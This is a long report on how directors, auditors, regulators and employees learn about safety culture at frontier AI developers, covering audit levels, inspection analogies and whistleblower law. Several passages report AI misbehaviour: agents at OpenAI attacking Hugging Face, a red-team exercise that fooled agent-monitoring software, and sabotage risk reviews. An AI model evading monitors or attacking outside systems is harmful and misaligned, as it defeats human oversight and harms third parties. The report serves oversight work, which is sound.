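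Directors also have to interpret a report that lists no concerns. Suppose ten employees notice the same serious problem, and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 20% chance of reporting it at a company where staff trust the reporting channel, and a 2% chance at one where they fear retaliation, the board hears nothing 11% of the time at the first company and 82% of the time at the second. On these invented figures, silence is about 7.6 times as likely at the company where staff fear retaliation. Directors can treat silence as evidence of fear only if they know from another source, such as an incident review, that there was a problem to report.

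Measure 8.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes an arrangement that is presumed to satisfy the requirement for clear responsibilities. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk management. Executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates, and at least one executive with no such duties monitors them. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, gives the board or independent body assurance that the system is adequate, with outside help as appropriate.

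Having a separate executive monitor safety helps directors because they can question someone who isn't responsible for launching products. That person may still depend on the chief executive for a bonus or promotion.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to check whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Directors could use this oversight to investigate a complaint like Leike's about computing power.

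A board could satisfy all of these rules and still miss fear or pressure among staff, as the table illustrates.

| Rule | What directors could receive | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, quarterly sharing | Reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the law, with the company's responses | Staff too frightened to use the channel, and pressure that falls short of a reportable danger |
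| Measure 8.1, oversight | Regular risk papers for a committee | Doubts that managers removed from the papers |
| Measure 8.1, assurance | An audit finding that staff completed every required test | Testers who softened their conclusions before the audit |
| Measure 8.2, resources | Figures on staff, budgets and computing power | A well-funded team that avoids tests likely to delay a launch |

SB 53's quarterly reports come closest to addressing the problem because they start with employees, but they depend on employees' willingness to speak up, which fear suppresses. Measure 8.3 of the Code mentions anonymous staff surveys as one possible indicator of a healthy risk culture. Directors who want to know more can meet a few testers of their own choosing, without the testers' managers, and ask when they last delayed a release and what happened to them afterwards.

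## What auditors and inspectors can see

Directors who doubt management's account of safety can ask outsiders to check it. A company may also invite outsiders to reassure customers or a regulator. People call most of this work auditing, but it usually concerns AI models rather than the people who build them.

### Three kinds of audit

A model test measures what an AI system can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can break into a computer network. A compliance check determines whether the company followed its safety framework or another set of rules. An organisational assessment examines how people make safety decisions. Assessors interview staff, sample records, observe meetings and compare written procedures with daily practice. Scholefield and colleagues propose a similar division for an international treaty, with separate audits of models, information security and governance.

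Suppose a tester asks for another week before a release and the manager refuses. A model test might still show that the model is safe enough, and a compliance check might show that staff completed every required test. Both results could be correct. An auditor would have to read the messages between the tester and the manager, or interview the tester, to learn that the company had put its release date first. The auditor would then need several similar cases to tell a habit from a single bad decision.

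Nearly all outside work on frontier AI has so far consisted of model tests. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of safety culture at any frontier developer. They warn against generalizing from an accurate finding about one part of a company to the whole. For instance, auditors may correctly report that a company controls its best-known product well without ever seeing a riskier model that only its staff use.

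Compliance checks reveal more about culture because they examine what the company did. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework promised a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether the company had followed its main procedural commitments. The review would not judge results. A check like this can still provide clues about culture, such as an approval dated after the release it was supposed to authorise. In 2026, Illinois passed the first US law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*.

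### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access to the organisation | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Organisation chart, written statements from management, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
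| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, past incidents, interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any decision or process, all relevant staff, continuous access to internal safety communications | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring tools |
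| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams, with inspections and interviews at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

Auditors' technical access also increases with each level. At AAL-1, they mostly send questions to several versions of a model and study the answers. At AAL-2, they see some of its internal workings, and at AAL-3 they can examine the whole model and its training data. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident records and checks on the computer hardware.

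Auditors explicitly assess safety culture only at AAL-3, but they can gather useful evidence at AAL-2, where they read release checklists and records of concerns that staff took to senior managers. They also interview staff to find out how decisions work in practice. AAL-3 auditors can follow major decisions as they happen, including exceptions to safety rules. This lets them hear objections and how others respond, whereas minutes written afterwards tend to record the argument that won.

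The paper's list of possible evidence includes informal conversations, meeting attendance, and walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish. The paper recommends thoroughly reviewing slow-changing matters such as culture once or twice a year, which may not be often enough for companies that change as fast as AI developers.

High technical assurance does not guarantee equal confidence about culture. The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-3 is that no undisclosed training runs took place above an agreed size. Auditors can check this against records of computing power, but no comparable record shows whether staff feel free to object. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote AI audits and would gain from wider use of the scheme. Even so, the paper judged only AAL-1 achievable at the time of writing and said AAL-3 might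 be feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon.

### How nuclear inspectors examine culture

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added safety culture to its regular oversight of reactors in 2006, partly because its ratings had missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Investigators later traced the damage partly to managers who had put production ahead of safety.

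The NRC examines a plant's safety culture most closely when the plant's performance falls into the worst category in which it is still allowed to run. The operator then commissions an outside assessment of its safety culture. NRC inspectors review that assessment and carry out their own, using interviews, group discussions, documents and observation of people at work, so they can check whether the operator's consultants reached a fair conclusion.

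A team of about 20 began such an inspection at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts in late 2016 and spent around three weeks on site. The public learned the inspectors' blunt early impression only because the team's leader accidentally sent an internal email to a local campaigner during the inspection. The leader wrote that the plant seemed overwhelmed just trying to run the station and that the team saw signs of a safety culture problem. The NRC's formal report the following spring was more measured and concluded that the plant could continue to operate safely. The two assessments are compatible, since a plant can have a poor culture and still meet its safety limits.

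The NRC also publishes the number of allegations it receives about each plant. An allegation is a claim that a plant has done something wrong or unsafe, and many come from people who work there. Plants can't edit these figures, which give outsiders a sign of their culture. Morrow and colleagues found that plants with worse survey scores tended to have more allegations, although the relationship was modest.

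The counts are hard to interpret because they are small. If 50 plants each average four allegations a year and nothing changes at any of them, two or three will still have at least eight in a given year by chance. A count can also rise because workers have begun to trust the regulator, or be low because they are afraid of it. The NRC therefore investigates before it draws conclusions, and an investigation can trace a problem to one department, which a yearly count cannot. In 2016, after looking into workers' concerns at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, the NRC told the operator that staff in the control-room department did not feel free to raise safety problems.

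### How the Dutch central bank examines culture

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began to supervise behaviour and culture at the banks it oversees. It hired organisational psychologists to work alongside its financial supervisors. They read board papers, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings, where they can see whether anyone contradicts the chief executive and whether an objection changes the decision or only delays it.

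This method reveals more of Schein's layer of underlying assumptions than checking documents does. If a board approves every proposal within minutes, its members may assume that challenging a proposal is disloyal, although none would say so in an interview. But directors may also agree quickly because they argued the matter out the week before, so the psychologists need interviews and documents as well.

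The programme did not prevent a serious failure at the country's largest bank. In 2018 ING paid €775 million to settle a criminal case over weak controls against money laundering between 2010 and 2016. Prosecutors found that the bank had put business ahead of compliance and understaffed the departments responsible for the controls. Most of those years fell after the central bank had begun its work on culture. Inspectors who observe a boardroom may learn little about an overworked department several levels below it. An AI developer could similarly have a well-run safety committee and a testing team with no time to do its work.

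Both regulators can insist on access. Reviewers of AI developers have mostly depended on an invitation.

### What AI developers have let reviewers see

METR conducted many of the published reviews, starting with reviews of documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also covers what the company removed from the public version. An outside reader who has seen the full text can warn the public if a company has cut something important. But in both cases, Anthropic wrote the argument that METR assessed and chose which claims to make.

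According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), in early 2026 it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information, including how the companies used these models themselves. One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic, trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR's *Updates* lists this exercise as lasting three weeks, along with a similar one at OpenAI, published in October 2026, that also found new vulnerabilities.

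The researcher's task was to find holes in software, though someone who spends three weeks inside a company will probably notice how its staff talk about safety. To assess culture, the researcher would also have had to ask whether staff already knew about the holes, whether anyone had asked for time to fix them, and how long the repairs took after the report.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have used public money to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found problems that the developers then fixed. In a few cases, government testers also saw internal documents and the models' written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it several times larger than METR at the time. It published more about its methods and findings than other governments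 did, but still only a limited amount.

These tests also examined models. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the deepest access that any outside evaluators had received by January 2026 and identified only one staff interview.

### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI let outsiders examine a serious incident while its own investigation was still under way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face the month before. Two of the three reviewers worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work, and took no payment from the company.

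OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the reviewers could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It also commented on the draft, and in response the reviewers changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of some passages. They state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, because a company that cut an important finding would have to accept a public notice of the cut or fall out with its reviewers.

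The reviewers' report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers' report was long because they studied the agents closely. They did not study the company as closely, since OpenAI's investigation process and its plans to prevent a recurrence were out of scope.

On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation and paused some evaluations after its agents had overloaded an internal system. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the attack followed within days. Wijk and colleagues record the approval but not who gave it, what that person knew, or whether anyone argued for a longer pause. An organisational assessor would have started with those questions. The answers might favour OpenAI, since its staff may have had good reason to think they had fixed the problem.

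OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The advisers gave OpenAI a second check on the technical facts but did not assess how its managers had weighed the risk of restarting.

In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the reviewers' access, citing press reports that the company had dictated the terms. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Auditors with access to minutes and correspondence could answer these last two questions.

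Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for its help and for bringing outsiders in early. The invitation is a mildly good sign about culture, because a company that wanted to hide the agents' behaviour would probably not have handed over the transcripts. The review's scope was reasonable for three people with six days, but it means readers cannot treat the review as a favourable verdict on OpenAI's decisions.

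### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client's money has a reason to avoid offending it. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before Enron's collapse in 2001, and Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Inspectors employed by the company they inspect face similar pressure. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, some Boeing employees checked aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of them perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

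Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from a source other than the audited company at AAL-3, but they acknowledge that there is little evidence on which arrangement works best.

METR largely avoids depending financially on the companies it reviews. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, though it does use significant amounts of free computing power from the companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it should not need to accept fees. It still needs the companies' permission to see anything confidential, and a company could punish a harsh review by not inviting it back.

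So far METR has published unwelcome findings without losing access to Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk from models that automate research. METR published both the original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and explained the differences so readers can check whether the criticism softened. METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn. This is good evidence about METR and Anthropic but weaker evidence about the industry, because the public rarely hears of reviewers whom a company declined to invite.

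Someone other than management could also choose the reviewer. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not used it when the report was published.

### When staff rehearse their answers

Companies often brief employees before an audit. Some of this is harmless, such as telling people which documents to bring, but it can also teach everyone to recite the policy. An auditor who asks "Do you feel able to raise concerns?" will mostly hear yes, just as nearly everyone in the nuclear survey agreed that they were personally responsible for safety.

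Answers about particular events are harder to rehearse than general ones. An auditor can ask a tester to describe the last unwelcome result, ask the manager about the same occasion, and then read the messages they exchanged. Honest accounts will differ in small ways because people remember different things. If several people use the same phrases and none can give an example, they have probably prepared together.

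The number of interviews and who selects the interviewees also matter. Suppose that 15 of a developer's 300 technical staff know that a manager suppressed a test result, and that each has a 30% chance of telling an auditor if interviewed. The table gives the chance that the auditor hears about it, based on these invented figures.

| Interviewees | Chance that at least one reports the suppressed result |
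|---|---|
| 1, chosen at random | 1.5% |
| 15, chosen at random | About 20% |
| 60, chosen at random | About 60% |
| 60, chosen by a manager who leaves out those who know | 0% |

Anonymity could improve these odds by making people more willing to talk. Records could also improve them by leading the auditor to the right team, for example when a planned test is missing from the results.

Observation has a different weakness, because people behave better when they know someone is watching. It is harder for a board to stay on its best behaviour for a year than for one meeting, particularly when a deadline is close, which is a good argument for the long engagements of AAL-3. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

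### When the findings stay confidential

Some secrecy is legitimate. A full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and in a small team a single quotation may identify the person who spoke. Companies also have a reason to limit what they share with reviewers, because reviewers may fail to keep it secure. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

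Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to directors, executives and in some cases regulators, and a shorter version to the public. The shorter version can still include details of how the auditors assessed culture without exposing anyone, such as the number of interviews, who chose the interviewees, how many meetings the auditors attended, which requests the company refused, and whether the auditors accept the redactions. Readers could then distinguish a conclusion based on 60 interviews from one based on a slide presentation by management.

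Confidentiality lets a company reveal only its favourable audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that would list each developer's lead auditor and recent conclusions. If developers had to enter each audit before it began, readers could at least see when one had gone months without a conclusion and ask what the auditor had found.

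## What only employees know and how it reaches outsiders

Staff already know much of what an auditor would spend weeks trying to find out. A tester who asks for another week before a release can tell from the manager's reaction whether objections are welcome. Engineers who have worked on several launches know, without being told, whether the company delays a release to finish a test or shortens the test to meet the deadline.

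Employees also notice what later happens to colleagues who objected. A colleague may get a dull project or stop being invited to a meeting, and either could have an innocent explanation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company insiders who want to raise concerns, has collected anonymous comments from such insiders. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" after using an official channel. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn which employees had attended whistleblowing training. Outsiders who read that a company offers such training would probably see it as a good sign.

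### How a survey turns experience into data

An anonymous survey can collect these experiences without exposing individuals. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, developed one of the best-established surveys of this kind after two fatal collisions, at Milan in 2001 and over Überlingen in 2002. Kirwan, Reader and colleagues, who worked on the programme, report in *Learning Curve* (2018) that Eurocontrol began using the survey in 2005 and has since applied it in 33 European states.

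Respondents rate about 55 statements on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The statements cover up to 11 topics, including management's commitment to safety, speaking up, reporting and fatigue. Some statements are for everyone and others only for operational staff. Respondents can add comments, and they give their role so that analysts can compare controllers with managers.

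The survey answers go straight to a third party, typically a university. Neither Eurocontrol nor the employer sees the raw data. After about a month, the third party analyses the answers. The survey team then presents the results to small groups of staff who do similar work and asks them to explain the results. Some employers consider these workshops the most valuable part. A low score for speaking up could mean that managers punish objections or that staff think objecting is pointless, and the two problems need different remedies. The process usually takes six months to a year.

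An AI developer could use the same procedure with different statements, such as "My manager would support me if I asked to delay a release to finish a test." Kirwan and colleagues had to change the questions considerably for aircraft designers at Airbus, whose work differs from that of pilots and controllers. To keep members of small teams anonymous, the analysts would have to combine their answers with those of a larger group, which could hide the answers that outsiders most want.

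People who fear retaliation may also not respond. Suppose that 120 of a developer's 300 technical staff are afraid to object. If 25% of them and 60% of their colleagues answer the survey, only 22% of respondents would report being afraid, although 40% of the staff are. The overall response rate would be 46%, close to that of the nuclear survey described earlier.

Outsiders may learn that a survey took place without learning the results. Auditors of European air traffic providers ask whether the provider has carried out a survey and has a plan for improvement. The airline KLM received about 11,000 replies to its survey, but had not released the key results when Kirwan and colleagues wrote. Results for one department can also mislead. The Airbus survey covered a design organisation of about 2,000 people in a company of 70,000, and its positive findings did not necessarily apply to the rest.

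### Surveys of AI developers' staff

Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of frontier developers' staff that gives a sample size and a response rate. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a 2024 report, commissioned by the US government, that relayed safety worries among workers at leading AI companies. Such accounts show that some employees were worried, but not how common the worry was.

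AIWI has been running a survey with Coventry University and was still collecting answers in mid-2026. It is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The core questions take five minutes, and an extended set on barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns takes ten more. Every question is optional, including the employer's name.

AIWI does not plan to compare companies, so respondents have little reason to protect or damage their employer's reputation. It tries to exclude impostors by asking questions that only insiders could answer and checking for inconsistent response patterns. But employees choose whether to take part, and AIWI cannot calculate a response rate unless it knows how many people received an invitation. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, but says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A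 cautious employee who noticed this might not answer.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* mentions an early finding, without figures, that "extremely low percentages" of insiders trust the government to respond quickly and knowledgeably to a report. If the finding holds up, it matters for the laws described below, because an official channel is of little use when few insiders trust the officials who run it.

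### The internal channel under SB 53

Employees who have a concern usually raise it inside the company first. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. To use it, a covered employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and report to its directors every quarter.

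The monthly updates let an employee judge whether the company is dealing with the problem or just waiting. If three updates in a row show no progress, the employee has a better reason to contact the authorities. To send the updates, the company needs a way to write to someone whose name it does not know, such as a two-way web portal.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI, warns that companies can probably still work out who made an anonymous report, especially if only covered employees may use the channel. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. The paper also finds that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe", which means that the facts would lead a reasonable person to the same conclusion. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion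 could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

Employees have some reason to be cautious about reporting internally. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. About 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had the people in 95% of the retaliation cases it documented. The two figures describe different populations. If they described the same one, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the others, but the true ratio could be quite different. Some difference is almost inevitable, because an employer can't retaliate over a report it doesn't know about.

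### Reporting to the authorities in California

SB 53 also protects covered employees who report concerns outside the company. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against them for a protected report or using a contract or policy to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

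The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be foreseeably at risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
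- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list. The public will learn about reports to the Attorney General mainly from an anonymised annual summary.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons, and it must meet the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence". This helps employees because the company holds most of the records about its motives. A court can also grant temporary relief before the case ends, and it must consider whether refusing that relief would discourage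 other covered employees from coming forward.

### Who is left out

The Institute for Law & AI considers the whistleblower provisions a partial success. It thinks their main achievement is to greatly increase the number of safety problems that staff can report. For the first time, employees have legal protection when they tell the authorities that a developer has made false public statements about its safety framework. Employees can often tell whether the company follows its framework, which outside readers usually cannot check.

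Critics object that too few people qualify as covered employees. The phrase "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" could include everyone who works on information security, or only a small team that studies catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. Meanwhile, employees have to decide whether to speak without knowing whether they are covered.

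An earlier draft of the California law protected more people. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes protections for both employees and contractors of large developers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. This matters because developers often hire contractors to attack models or test them for dangerous abilities, and these contractors may be the first to see a problem.

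In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) argues that SB 53's definitions will make claims expensive and hard to win. SB 53 protects warnings about a danger before anyone has been hurt, so Luskin goes too far in objecting that whistleblowing should not have to wait for such dramatic harm. The objection to the size of the threshold is stronger, because a tester may have good reason to think a model is dangerous without being able to estimate whether it would harm 20 people or 200.

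Supporters can reply that California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects other staff. It covers any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, either to a government agency or to a suitable person inside the company. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights. The table combines the two laws.

| Who makes the report | Violation of SB 53 | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
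|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Other employee | Protected by the general law | Not protected by either law |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Generally not protected | Not protected by either law |

The reply is convincing for the first type of report. If a product engineer learns that the company skipped a test its published framework requires, the engineer can report a violation without being a covered employee. But if the company faithfully followed a bad framework, only covered employees are protected when they report the danger. Contractors might still argue in court that a long, full-time engagement makes them employees, and Luskin points out that California's courts also allow some claims over dismissals that violate public policy.

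SB 53 has other weaknesses, even for the employees it covers. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer, although a lawsuit by the employee could cost more. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no violation. Employees may also be unsure whether the law applies to their employer. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers under the law. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, also named Google and Anthropic among the developers subject to Californian and EU rules.

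### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Two disputes in 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to identify retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that in October, three more people whom OpenAI had fired said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

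Both explanations of a dismissal can be partly true, since an outspoken employee may also have broken a rule. It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rule but had never criticised its safety work. If it only warned them, retaliation would become a much more likely explanation. OpenAI has those records, and a lawsuit might make them public.

SB 53 might not help any of the four. Even serious concerns about a product's effects on children would probably fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. The three fired in October would have to show that they had made a protected report to one of the permitted recipients. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats their dismissal as evidence against self-regulation. Koch leads AIWI and writes as an advocate, but talks to more insiders than most people do.

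Employees who believe that OpenAI dismissed colleagues for criticizing it may keep quiet themselves, even if they are wrong about the company's motives.

### Protection in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people than SB 53 does. It covers contractors, former employees, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and people who help someone make a report. Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. SB 53 requires more frequent updates, but only from large frontier developers.

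The employer also has a heavier burden of proof than in California. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected, whereas in California the employee first has to produce evidence of a connection.

The directive protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, which OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarises in an appendix for its EU staff. They include cases where nobody took appropriate action on an earlier report within the legal time limits, where the public faces imminent or manifest danger, and where a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. An employee in Dublin could therefore be legally protected for a disclosure that SB 53 would not protect in San Francisco.

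California's law is broader than the directive in one respect. It protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken, whereas the directive protects reports about breaches of EU law.

In November 2025 the AI Office launched a tool for securely reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025). The tool gives the regulator information that the developer has not selected. Under the AI Act's original timetable, however, the directive's protection for people who report breaches of the act began only in August 2026. Anyone who used the tool before then had to rely on anonymity or on a connection to another EU law. Many frontier developers also employ most of their staff in the United States, which has no general federal law against retaliation for private-sector whistleblowers, according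 to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

### The 2024 dispute over silence agreements

Contracts can stop information from reaching outsiders even when no one retaliates. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later counted departures from OpenAI's safety teams, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million. OpenAI removed the terms after press coverage.

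In a second complaint in July, insiders said that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never barred such disclosures. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, according to The Information.

Between the two disputes, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws protect reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. SB 53 later addressed part of their concern by protecting some reports of dangers that break no law.

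Before May 2024, outsiders who did not know about OpenAI's agreements could easily have mistaken former employees' silence for approval.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now promises that non-disparagement clauses will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the clauses exist. The second promise is useful because outsiders can learn of a secret restriction only if someone breaks it. Staff must still protect confidential information, so someone could say that a model worried them but be unable to describe the test results.

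### Which developers publish their policies

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their whistleblowing policies, though Anthropic's covers only violations of its safety framework. OpenAI first published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

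OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and its policy confirms that employees and contractors may contact outside authorities without telling the company. Safety concerns go to the compliance team, which consults experts and can pass a concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI treats this process as a check that the right people made the decision with enough information, not as a formal investigation. An employee who thinks well-informed managers made a reckless choice may therefore get little from it.

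AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from a frontier developer, but found no mention of SB 53's monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or annual notices to staff. OpenAI may do all of these without saying so. The policy also classes leaks to the media as misconduct, and OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but a specific warning about a model may do both.

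Anthropic's policy initially sent reports from staff to the executive in charge of its safety framework, or to the company's president if the report was about that executive. By July 2026 Anthropic had committed to let staff choose between recipients, including an executive who does not report to the framework's head, and to include a board member among the recipients if the framework's head is accused. It also promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Those employees and METR's reviewers can object if the public version leaves out something important.

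Outsiders have also scored policies they could not read in full. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, with individual criteria scored as high as 10. Anthropic had no public policy at the time and described its rules to the institute in a questionnaire, so its score depended partly on its own account.

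A published whistleblowing policy at least gives employees something to quote when a manager ignores it, but it is weak evidence that they trust the reporting channel. One unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish these policies. The letter would be a more informative sign if outsiders knew which company sent it.

### What a small number of reports means

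A low number of reports can mean that a company has few problems or that its staff are afraid to report them. Suppose employees at one developer notice 50 serious problems a year and report 10% of them, while employees at another notice 10 and report 50%. Each company receives five reports, so a chart of reports per year would make them look equally safe, although the first has 45 unreported problems and the second has five.

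A staff survey could help tell them apart by asking whether respondents saw a serious problem in the past year and whether they reported it. Other figures from the reporting system would also help, such as how many reports the company confirmed and how many of the people who made reports left within a year. AIWI urges companies to publish this kind of information and cites a study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its reporting system in a review with METR, but AIWI had found no AI company that regularly published such figures.

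Research on other industries suggests that a larger number of reports can be a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, but well-run companies may also be better at encouraging people to report, so the study does not prove that reporting prevented fines or lawsuits.

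Reports to outsiders are a worse sign than internal ones, as the allegations in the nuclear industry suggested. If a developer's internal reports fell while reports about it to the Attorney General rose, its directors could notice the fall and the Attorney General the rise, but neither would automatically receive both figures.

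## What California's SB 53 reveals, and to whom

Under SB 53, the public can read a developer's safety framework and its reports on new models. A state office receives confidential reports on incidents and on the risks of models the developer uses internally. Directors and employees learn what happens to internal complaints.

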